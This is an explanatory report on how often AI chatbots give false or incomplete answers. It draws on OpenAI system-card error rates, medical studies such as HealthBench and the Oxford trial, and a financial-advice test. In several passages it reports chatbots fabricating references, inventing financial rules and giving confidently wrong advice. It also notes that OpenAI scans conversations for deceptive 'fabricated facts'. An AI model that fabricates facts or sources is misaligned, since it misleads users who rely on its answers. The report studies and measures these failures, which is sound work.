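| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

ChatGPT sent harder questions to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, and most questions to the faster gpt-5-main. So gpt-5-main's figure of 11.6%, or about one answer in nine, was probably a better guide for most users than gpt-5-thinking's 4.8%. Both figures are far below the 40% of SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions that gpt-5-thinking got wrong without search.

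### How far to trust the grader

To check the grader, OpenAI asked people to judge the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed.

Agreement of 75% between the grader and the people who checked it is surprisingly low, given how few claims are wrong. Someone who marked every gpt-5-thinking claim correct without reading it would have agreed with the grader about 95% of the time. The grader rejected at most 13% of any model's claims and tended to find more errors than the people did, so a random sample would be unlikely to produce this much disagreement. OpenAI probably checked a set with many doubtful claims, which are harder to agree on.

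Even a good grader can distort a low error rate. Suppose that 3% of claims are wrong, and that the grader catches 80% of those but also rejects 2% of the true ones. The measured error rate would be 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 4.3%, and nearly half of the rejected claims would be true. This affects comparisons between models less, since the same grader checks them all, so the fall from o3's 12.7% to gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% is better established than the 4.5% itself. Like other counts of claims, neither figure includes omissions.

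### From wrong claims to wrong answers

The published figures are enough to work out how many claims an average answer contained. For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims make up 95.5% of the total, so the total is 7.2 ÷ 0.955, or about 7.5. About 0.34 of these are wrong, which is one wrong claim in every three answers. If errors fell independently of one another, the share of answers with at least one would be

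1 − (1 − 0.045)^7.5 ≈ 29%

The same calculation for all four models gives much higher figures than the ones OpenAI reported for major errors.

| | Claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Answers with any error, if independent | Answers with a major error, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 0.34 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 1.12 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 0.63 | 48% | 11.6% |
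| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 1.01 | 66% | 20.6% |

The last two columns count different things, so comparing them doesn't show that errors bunch together in a few very bad answers. The 29% includes errors of any size, even the wrong month for a bridge's opening, while the 4.8% leaves out such small slips.

Two different patterns would produce major errors in 4.8% of answers. In the first, errors are scattered at random and most are minor. Only about 0.65% of all claims, or one in seven of the wrong claims, would then need to contain a major error. In the second, every error is major and they all occur in 4.8% of the answers. Each of those answers would then contain about seven wrong claims, nearly as many as the total number of claims in an average answer. That can happen when a chatbot describes the wrong person throughout, but it can't be the usual case, so a good part of the errors must be minor.

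Measuring how much errors bunch would require the number of claims and errors in each answer. Even the share of answers with an error of any size would help. If it were 15%, for example, each flawed answer would contain more than two errors on average. Differences in answer length would explain some of the gap between 15% and 29%, since a long answer can contain several errors while many short ones have none. Das and colleagues published corresponding figures for their legal systems and found only mild bunching.

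Error rates from different system cards can't be compared directly. AIgazine reports that in the later card for GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Thinking had errors in 1.1% of its claims, a quarter of the August figure, but major errors in 7.3% of its answers, one and a half times the August figure. The model was nominally the same, so OpenAI had presumably changed the prompts or the grading. In the newer test, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Thinking, with rates of 0.8% and 5.8%, while GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse, with 1.5% and 8.8%.

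### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's 2026 system cards focus on harder material, conversations in which ChatGPT users reported an answer as factually wrong. OpenAI removes identifying details from these conversations and tests new models on them. It had already used real examples flagged as untrue to test GPT-4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: one representing ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, one of flagged conversations, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The grader again has web access, but OpenAI now counts answers with any factual error, however small, whereas the 2025 card counted only major ones. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not show how often ordinary ChatGPT answers are wrong.

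The table gives the changes from one model to the next.

| Model, 2026 | Compared with | Flagged conversations | Medical, legal and financial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer wrong claims | 52.5% fewer wrong claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rate about 30% lower | Error rate over 60% lower |
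| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rate about 60% lower | Error rate about 60% lower |

The May percentages are OpenAI's, as quoted by The Verge. The July percentages come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the August ones from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Luna became the default for free users, and Sol went to paying users. The Decoder gives more exact figures for the August models on the medical, legal and financial prompts, where the share of answers with at least one error fell by 68% for Sol and 62% for Luna.

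If the tests stayed the same, the May and August improvements multiply, and Sol's error rate on those prompts would be about a fifth of GPT-5.3 Instant's (0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19). That is a large gain in a few months, but a user deciding whether to rely on an answer also needs to know the actual error rate. Sol's would be about 10% if GPT-5.3 Instant's was 50%, but only about 2% if it was 10%.

OpenAI has kept the test for its next generation of models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) both include a section on cases that users flagged.

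Here too, the result depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-5.4 got at most about 81% of its claims right, since 1.23 times 81% is about 100%. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. The share of answers with an error fell by only 3%, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

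A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. GPT-5.4 makes ten claims per answer and gets 10% of them wrong, so if errors are independent, 65% of its answers contain at least one. GPT-5.5 gets only 7.7% of its claims wrong, but 63% of its answers still contain an error because it makes 12 or 13 claims in each.

### Why flagged cases look worse, and what they leave out

Suppose that the old model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and users flag five of those errors. A new model might fail on two of the five flagged questions and on 30 of the full 1,000, which gives it an error rate of 40% on the flagged questions and 3% overall. The flagged questions are also likely to be hard for any model, for instance because web pages disagree about the answer.

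Selecting flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. These conversations reflect the particular weaknesses of earlier models, so a new model with different weaknesses will do better on them even if it is no more accurate in general. The results in the July card for GPT-5.6 are consistent with this. OpenAI counted both whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors in total.

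This effect is probably small for the August version of Sol, because its error rate fell by roughly 60% on all three sets of prompts, and OpenAI built only one of them from users' complaints.

Flags miss many errors because people mostly ask about things they don't know. Someone who asks when a museum opened can't tell from a well-written reply that the year is wrong. They may find out later by checking elsewhere or acting on the answer, but by then they may have closed the conversation and have little reason to go back and report the error. Al-Sibai's *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say* quotes a ChatGPT user who wondered how often they had accepted false information because they hadn't checked it. One user's worry doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the gap in the data. Some flags will also be mistaken, because a user can disbelieve a true statement.

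OpenAI also has a method that doesn't depend on complaints. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a random sample of text conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let the company use their data, and had Sol write a new final answer to each. A model then labelled the answers for several kinds of misconduct, including "fabricated facts". The results don't give a reliable error rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI treats fabricated facts as a form of deception, which is narrower than factual error, and because the labels are unreliable. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it said that the rate was very low and the model labelling this category was known to be less precise. The replayed conversations also differ from real use. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the rates for the various kinds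 of misconduct were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

### Repeated questions as a sign of trouble

Users who never press a button may still signal a problem by asking again. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for such signs in more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health, nearly all of them with ChatGPT. The conversations came from American users of ChatGPT and Gemini who were paid to share their histories from July to October 2025.

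The researchers looked for users repeating or rewording an earlier request, and for users asking for clarification after an apparent misunderstanding. Both were more common when people wanted research, comparisons or an analysis of their own situation, or were trying to learn something. They were less common when people wanted a simple piece of information.

No single feature of the answers explained the difference. Long answers were not always harder to follow, and headings and lists did not always help. In short answers, a more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests, but this association weakened as the answers grew longer. The pattern appeared in both finance and health.

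Wang and colleagues treat these behaviours as signs that an answer was hard to process, and did not set out to measure accuracy. A user may get a correct explanation of an index fund, find it full of jargon, and ask again. Another may get a wrong figure for the fund's yearly charge, thank the chatbot and leave. Only the first conversation contains a sign of trouble, even though its answer was correct. People also reword a request because they have thought of a better question. Freeman and Beaver, whom Wang and colleagues cite, studied nearly 3,000 exchanges with a virtual assistant and found that users restated requests even when the assistant had apparently understood them.

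The low rate for simple information is a particular reason for caution. A wrong date or price is easy to read, so it gives the user no reason to ask again. Longer explanations give users more to check, but this helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Friedman and others in which people judged explanations based on faulty AI reasoning. They detected errors most accurately when the explanations were of medium length.

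A company could still use repeated questions to find errors if it first measured how well repetition predicts them. It would have to fact-check one random sample of conversations with repeated questions and another without, then compare the error rates. If the rates were similar, repeated questions could help improve how chatbots explain things, but they wouldn't help find false statements.

### What outsiders can check

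Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's traffic tests without access to private conversations, so they have to trust the company's claim that the prompts are representative. They also can't read the marked answers to see what it counts as a major error.

The GPT-5 card does include a test that others can reproduce. Its questions come from LongFact and from FActScore, a public set that asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI also published the instructions for its grader, o3, which listed the claims in each answer, then checked them on the web in batches of ten. In this test gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without web search. Because o3 also graded its own answers, any bias towards them should have narrowed the gap.

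The gap was smaller on real prompts, where gpt-5-thinking's error rate was a little over a third of o3's. An outsider who could test the models only on the public questions would have overestimated how much ChatGPT had improved for its users.

The closest public substitute for OpenAI's data is WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. OpenAI had reason to doubt how well it represents private traffic, since people who share their chats may leave out sensitive subjects and the ways people use chatbots have changed since the collection began. To check, the company had five of its models write new final answers to about 100,000 of the conversations and graded those answers for misconduct and safety problems.

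Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish error rates like OpenAI's for their own users' conversations. Such figures would be hard to compare anyway, because people may ask Claude and Gemini different questions than they ask ChatGPT, and each company would use its own grader. Tests that use the same questions for all three chatbots, such as AA-Omniscience, are more useful for choosing between them.

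## Patients' questions: wrong, incomplete and misunderstood medical answers

Checking the claims in an answer, as OpenAI's grader does, doesn't show whether the chatbot should have asked a question first. For example, a parent who says their child swallowed a coin needs different advice if the object might have been a battery. Medical researchers therefore often ask doctors to read whole answers and mark what is missing as well as what is false.

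### What doctors found wrong in 888 answers

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four free chatbots on 222 questions between September and December 2024. The questions came from search-engine suggestions and were short and plain, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" and "What should I do when my child can't poop?" The study used only questions that asked for advice about diagnosis or treatment, because people may act on the answers. Fifteen doctors licensed in the United States marked the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

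A doctor marked an answer as "problematic" if it was worse than what a specialist would have written. Such an answer could contain dangerous advice or a false or outdated statement, omit an important fact or a necessary question about the patient, or be confusing. Even an accurate answer could be marked problematic if it put a vital warning at the end, where few patients would read it.

| | Problematic answers, of 222 | Share | Average rating, from 1 to 5 |
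|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 | 21.6% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61 | 27.5% | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 31.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 (15 answers from 3.0) | 96 | 43.2% | 3.38 |

The companies have since replaced all of these models. The difference between Claude and GPT-4o in the table could be due to chance, but their difference in safety is too large for that. The doctors judged 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.5% of GPT-4o's and 13.1% of Llama's.

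Some of the unsafe answers contained false information. When asked whether a mother with herpes can breastfeed, Gemini said she could express milk from the affected breast and bottle-feed it to the baby. That milk can infect the baby, and herpes is often fatal in infants.

Other advice was right for some patients and dangerous for others. When a parent asked about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a baby. Water is harmless for a five-year-old, but it can fatally upset the balance of salts in a young infant's blood. Several chatbots recommended water for infants in reply to several questions.

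Chatbots also accepted the user's account too readily. When a parent said their child had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o recommended staying calm, watching for symptoms and calling the paediatrician. It did not check whether the parent was sure the object was a penny. A parent who didn't see the child swallow it may not know whether it was a penny or a button battery, which a doctor has to remove urgently.

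The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient. All four chatbots gave problematic answers to "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?" The right advice depends on the stage of pregnancy, because the likely causes of bleeding early on differ from those near the end. Nearly every answer in the study gave advice without first asking questions, but the doctors counted this as a fault only when it made the advice worse. Laban and colleagues found that models also filled gaps in requests with assumptions in non-medical tasks.

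The chatbots mostly failed on different questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and all four failed on nine. On the other 133, some passed and others failed. A patient who asks a second chatbot will therefore often get a better or worse answer, and may not be able to tell which.

Only one doctor marked each answer, and doctors disagree about safety. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a November 2026 study from Nigeria, clinicians' agreement on the safety of written advice was only 0.44 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on the other qualities they rated. Some verdicts in the American study are also debatable. A user who wanted to lose weight in ten days got advice from Llama to eat 500 to 750 fewer calories a day. The reviewer objected that this could be unsafe, especially for women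 or children, but many people would regard it as ordinary diet advice for an adult.

The paper estimates that chatbots could be giving Americans more than two million unsafe answers a month. It gets this figure by applying a 5% error rate to the 43 million people who ask chatbots medical questions at least monthly. But that rate is for the riskiest kind of question, such as how to treat a baby's fever, and asking what a brain aneurysm is carries less risk.

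Draelos and colleagues argue that doctors probably give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because a doctor often knows the patient and can look at the medical record. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, as they had no answers written by doctors to compare with the chatbots'.

A smaller test of newer models had better results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, from November 2026, tested four chatbots on 11 questions about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none, and none of the 44 answers was potentially harmful. But if 5% of answers were harmful, a sample of 44 would contain none about one time in ten. Wrong answers about a wrist injury are also less dangerous than wrong answers about newborn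 babies.

### Questions that invite misinformation

In April 2026 many news reports said that chatbots give poor answers to half of all medical questions. They were describing a paper in BMJ Open, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller, Marcon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked the questions in February 2025 and chose them to draw out bad advice.

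The researchers gave five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions each, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) gives examples, including "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?" Hedrih lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, from November 2022, so at least one of the models was already old.

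Two experts in each subject rated the answers. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed the answer without professional guidance. The experts also looked for false balance, in which an answer gives unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

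The form of the question made a large difference. Half of the questions were closed, usually with one correct answer, and half were open, typically asking for a list. The table combines the published counts.

| Of 125 answers each | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | 75 | 41 | 9 |
| Open questions | 51 | 34 | 40 |

An open question such as the one about supplements contains an assumption, in this case that a healthy person needs them, and a chatbot that simply supplies the list accepts it. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science who wrote about the audit for ScienceAlert, argues that most real health questions are open, so the worse figure is closer to ordinary use. But the researchers worded their questions to push chatbots towards bad advice, which they acknowledge may have overstated the problem.

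The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about a quarter of the answers were problematic. They did worst on nutrition, followed by athletic performance. Eickhoff attributes this to the extensive, well-organised research on vaccines and cancer, whereas advice about diet is contradictory and has less evidence behind it. Popular myths about vaccines and cancer have also been refuted many times in print, which probably helps chatbots, as refutations did with the propaganda stories in NPR's test.

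Differences between the chatbots were mostly too small to matter. BMJ Group's press release says that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, but ScienceAlert reports that 58% were problematic, whether highly or less so. ScienceAlert must be right, because the paper's statistics show that Grok's rate of highly problematic answers was only modestly above average.

The researchers also asked each chatbot for ten scientific references on each subject. None of the 25 lists was fully accurate, and the median score for completeness was 40%. Some references had the wrong authors or broken links, and others pointed to papers that don't exist. Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, and between 10% and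 58% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less misleading than inventing them. Fan and colleagues' results for medical guidelines show that web search reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### From the right diagnosis to the wrong decision

Doctors who mark a chatbot's answers can't see what a patient would do with them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led by the University of Oxford, that tested this with 1,298 people in the UK.

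Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

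| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

Conversation records show that information was lost at two points. Users often left out important details, and the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of conversations, compared with 95% when it was given the full scenario. The larger loss came when users had to decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe, because it usually suggested more than one condition and some were wrong. At most about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition included one in their final answer.

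Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

Difficult language may add to the problem. Tiller and colleagues found that all five chatbots wrote at a level suited to college students. In the wrist-injury test, ChatGPT 5.5 wrote at about an American eighth-grade reading level, and Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote at an eleventh-grade level. The study's target for patient information was sixth grade.

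Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so better communication alone would not have made them reliable. The level of care often matters more to a patient than the diagnosis, since someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to have identified the condition.

The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill. A real patient can notice another symptom when a chatbot asks about it, but may also be frightened or in pain. The three models are now old, and a model that asks better questions might miss less information. Simulated users would be a poor way to test this, because when the researchers replaced the participants with language models, the results were better than with real people.

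Even a complete description of a patient's symptoms leaves out blood test results. In a JAMA Network Open study described by ScienceAlert, 21 models given only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time. With examination findings and laboratory results, accuracy rose above 90%. Listing the right set is harder than naming one relevant condition, which was enough in the Oxford trial.

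### How HealthBench marks an answer

OpenAI built HealthBench to apply doctors' judgement without having doctors read every answer. It consists of 5,000 realistic conversations, some with patients and some with health professionals. The model being tested replies to the last message, and a model grader checks the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries took part, and National Law Review's *HealthBench* puts the number of criteria at 48,562.

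Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative if it describes something harmful. The score is the points earned divided by the most that a reply could earn. Suppose that a parent writes "My baby feels hot. What should I do?" and the doctors' criteria are these invented ones:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs emergency care | 10 | Yes |
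| Asks how old the baby is | 8 | No |
| Uses plain language | 4 | Yes |
| Recommends giving a newborn water | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of a possible 22, or 27%. It would get 64% without the advice about water. Aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children, but a reply that recommended it instead would also get 64%, because no criterion mentions aspirin. Draelos and colleagues object that there are countless ways to give bad medical advice, and HealthBench penalises only those that a doctor thought to write down.

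Many of the points missing from a score of 57 are for useful things the reply could have added, so the score doesn't mean that 43% of answers are wrong.

When Arora, Wei and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, models did relatively well at sending people to emergency care but worse at giving complete answers and asking for missing context. The doctors in Draelos and colleagues' study also found that chatbots left out information and didn't ask questions they should have.

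A long reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. On the main test, a model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters its replies run over 2,000, and gains points at the same rate if they are under 2,000. The last column below is for HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on what clinicians ask.

| | HealthBench, unadjusted | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench Professional, adjusted |
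|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 60.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the best unadjusted score on the main test and the worst adjusted one, because its replies averaged more than 4,200 characters.

The adjusted scores on the main test show no progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI believes that the best models are close to the test's noise ceiling, where differences in score reflect flaws in the marking more than differences between models. Results on HealthBench Consensus, a version limited to criteria on which several doctors agreed, fit this view, with all of these models scoring between 94 and 97. But the flat scores could also mean that answers to patients have improved little, since the large gains are on the test for clinicians.

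The newest scores are for HealthBench Professional. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, the software company Vellum listed its score as 63.4, compared with 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. The lower score for Fable 5.1 shows that a newer model is not always better on this test. Later that month, OpenAI corrected its HealthBench results for Astra because of a misconfiguration, so the launch figure may no longer hold.

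Arora and colleagues also found that doctors who wrote replies without AI scored lower than the models. Doctors who could edit replies from September 2024 models improved them, but they could not improve on replies from April 2025 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors rarely write long replies to strangers and the unadjusted scoring favoured long replies. It also leaves out consultations, where doctors can examine the patient and ask further questions.

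### What a one-letter test measures

AJMC's *AI Chatbots Score Below 28% on Colorectal Cancer Questions* (July 2026) reported a result that seems to contradict HealthBench. Chen, Tan and colleagues gave six models 137 multiple-choice questions based on China's 2023 colorectal cancer guidelines and required them to reply with only the letter of the answer.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27.7% |
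| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.9% |

GPT-5.1 scored 95 on HealthBench Consensus. The two tests cover different material, but a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain an 80-point gap.

Four of the six models scored well below 25%, which is about what blind guessing would get on questions with four options and one right answer. If the questions had that form, something other than ignorance must have lowered the scores. If some questions had several correct letters, guessing would score lower, but a model that knew most of the answer would also fail for missing one letter.

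The researchers attribute the results to the ban on explanations and describe the test as a deliberate stress test. Models often do better when they can write out their reasoning, and AJMC cites earlier work that found a 15 to 20% gain in medical accuracy. That gain would still leave all six models with low scores. The guidelines may also have affected the scores, because a reply that follows another country's practice can be wrong under China's guidelines.

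Chen and colleagues sorted the errors into failures to recall a fact (65%), faulty reasoning (25%) and hallucinations (10%). In one typical error, models chose the radiation dose for a long course of treatment when the question specified a short one. But a one-letter answer doesn't show whether a model misread the question, forgot the dose or guessed.

Patients would almost never use a chatbot this way. The test is relevant to clinicians who want a quick answer without an explanation, and even for them it mainly shows that they should ask for the reasoning and check the guideline. It can't show whether a chatbot would explain a bowel cancer diagnosis correctly, or tell someone with blood in their stool to see a doctor.

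### Which medical uses the evidence supports

The evidence most strongly supports using chatbots to explain a condition that a doctor has already diagnosed, and to answer questions with a settled answer, such as whether a vaccine works. Chatbots still make mistakes, as the wrist-injury test shows, but the patient has a doctor who can correct them. Using a chatbot to prepare questions for an appointment carries little risk for the same reason.

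The Nigerian study also offers some support for using chatbots to assist health workers. Clinicians rated replies that frontline workers wrote with GPT's help as safer than replies written without it. The raters had no specific instructions to look for hallucinations, so the finding supports using chatbots to help draft replies that a trained person reviews, but not to reply to patients automatically.

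The evidence doesn't support relying on a chatbot to decide whether symptoms can wait. In the Oxford trial, the models often recommended the wrong level of care, and people who used them did no better than people who didn't. OpenAI's figures show far fewer wrong claims on difficult medical prompts in 2026, but a model that makes fewer false statements can still omit a crucial question. A chatbot's reassurance deserves much less weight than its advice to seek urgent care, which is worth following because a needless visit usually does less harm than a missed emergency.

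Treatment advice is riskiest when the right answer depends on the patient. A baby's age, a pregnancy, kidney disease or another medicine can make ordinary advice dangerous, and the chatbot may not ask about them. Stating these details in the first message should help, but a pharmacist or doctor should still confirm any dose or new treatment. Chatbots are also a poor source of advice on supplements and unproven therapies. A medical reference from a chatbot is useful only after the reader has checked that it supports the chatbot's claim.

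## Money questions: missing figures, old rules and invented rules

Financial advice that is sound for most people can still cost the person who asked money. Governments also change tax rates and allowances, so an answer that was right last year may be wrong now. For *Artificial Authority* (2026), the British software company Saturn put 121 financial questions to 18 AI models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The questions covered subjects such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, as Randall reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026). Each model answered each question five times, for a total of 10,890 answers. Saturn left one retired model out of its averages.

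Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers and, according to Randall, has more than 750 firms as customers. Those firms compete with free chatbots for people who want advice, so a high failure rate benefits both them and Saturn. Saturn also chose the questions and decided what a complete answer had to contain. Both choices affect the failure rate, but they affect the comparisons between models less, because every model was given the same questions and judged by the same standard.

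### Pass rates and the all-pass standard

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 current models | 43% | 57% |
| Easy questions | 54% | 46% |
| Hard questions | 12% | 88% |
| Free models | 37% | 63% |
| Paid models | 51% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (paid, best overall) | 61% | 39% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (best free model) | 44% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 18% | 82% |

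Easy questions tested general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. Hard questions described situations with several parts, where tax rules interacted and the answer needed precise figures. Even Claude Opus 5 failed on these 67% of the time, and Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models failed 99%.

An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Under the same all-or-nothing marking, an otherwise correct answer about bleach would fail if it left out one warning.

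Even fairly good answers often fail under this standard. Suppose a question has eight required points and a model includes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time, which matches Saturn's average. With 20 required points, it would pass 12% of the time, which matches Saturn's average for hard questions. These numbers of points are invented, but the calculation shows that models could do much worse on hard questions without being any less reliable on each point.

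Asking each question five times makes the average steadier. But an average of 43% could mean that a model always passes the same 43% of questions and fails the rest, or that it passes most questions on some attempts and fails them on others. Asking twice and comparing the answers would catch many errors in the second case and almost none in the first.

### Incomplete answers and false ones

Randall reports the share of failures that Saturn attributed to each of four kinds of fault. Multiplying each share by 0.57 gives that fault's approximate share of all answers.

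| Fault | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All other faults | 36.1% | 20.6% |

The two kinds of incomplete answer account for more than half of the recorded failures and about 32% of all answers.

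The conversion assumes that Saturn recorded one fault for each failed answer, and that the breakdown covers the same 17 models as the 57% failure rate. If Saturn recorded every fault, and failed answers averaged two each, 100 answers would contain 114 faults. About seven of those would be invented rules, so up to 7% of answers could contain one, twice the share in the table.

An earlier test of ChatGPT also found more incomplete answers than plainly false ones. DIY Investor's *ChatGPT should not be trusted with financial advice* reports that industry experts judged 65% of the answers correct, 29% incomplete or misleading, and 6% entirely wrong.

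*Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) gives two examples of harmful answers from Saturn's test. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the UK tax authority. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday, a period in which the lender lets a customer stop paying, would not affect their credit score. Saturn counted this as false. The models wrote wrong answers as fluently and confidently as right ones, so readers could not identify the errors by tone.

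"Wrong or incomplete 57% of the time" is an accurate summary, but "wrong 57% of the time" is not a fair one if "wrong" means false. Assuming each failed answer had only one fault, about 5% of answers failed because of an invented or outdated rule. Randall doesn't break down the other faults, but even if all of them were false statements, only about 25% of answers would have failed because of a false statement.

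An omission can still cost as much as a false figure. The general limit on pension saving with tax relief is £60,000 a year, but it drops to £10,000 for many people who have already begun to take taxable money out of a pension pot. If a 60-year-old in that position asks how much they can pay in and the chatbot gives only the general limit, they could face a tax charge even though the rule it gave is correct. For someone about to move money, 57% is a reasonable estimate of how often an answer lacks something that Saturn's staff consider necessary. Omissions are less of a worry for someone who only wants to know what a pension is.

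Coverage of the study doesn't include a pass rate for human advisers. An adviser answering the same questions in writing might also leave out one required point in eight, though advisers usually know more about the client and can ask for details they don't have.

Omissions may also explain why ChatGPT-5.6 Luna does much worse in Saturn's test than in OpenAI's. An answer that leaves out a deadline can still pass OpenAI's test.

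### What paying for a model changes

Free models failed 14 percentage points more often than paid ones. The gap among free models was larger, at 26 points between Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, so someone who doesn't pay can still avoid many failures by choosing well. However, Luna's score may overstate how well it performs for free users. Saturn lists the model as "Luna (max)", which probably means the highest reasoning setting, and a free account may not use that setting by default.

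The headline average also depends on the mix of free and paid models. If about ten of the 17 models were free, error rates of 63% for free models and 49% for paid ones average out at 57%. Testing only the paid models would have produced a headline figure of 49%.

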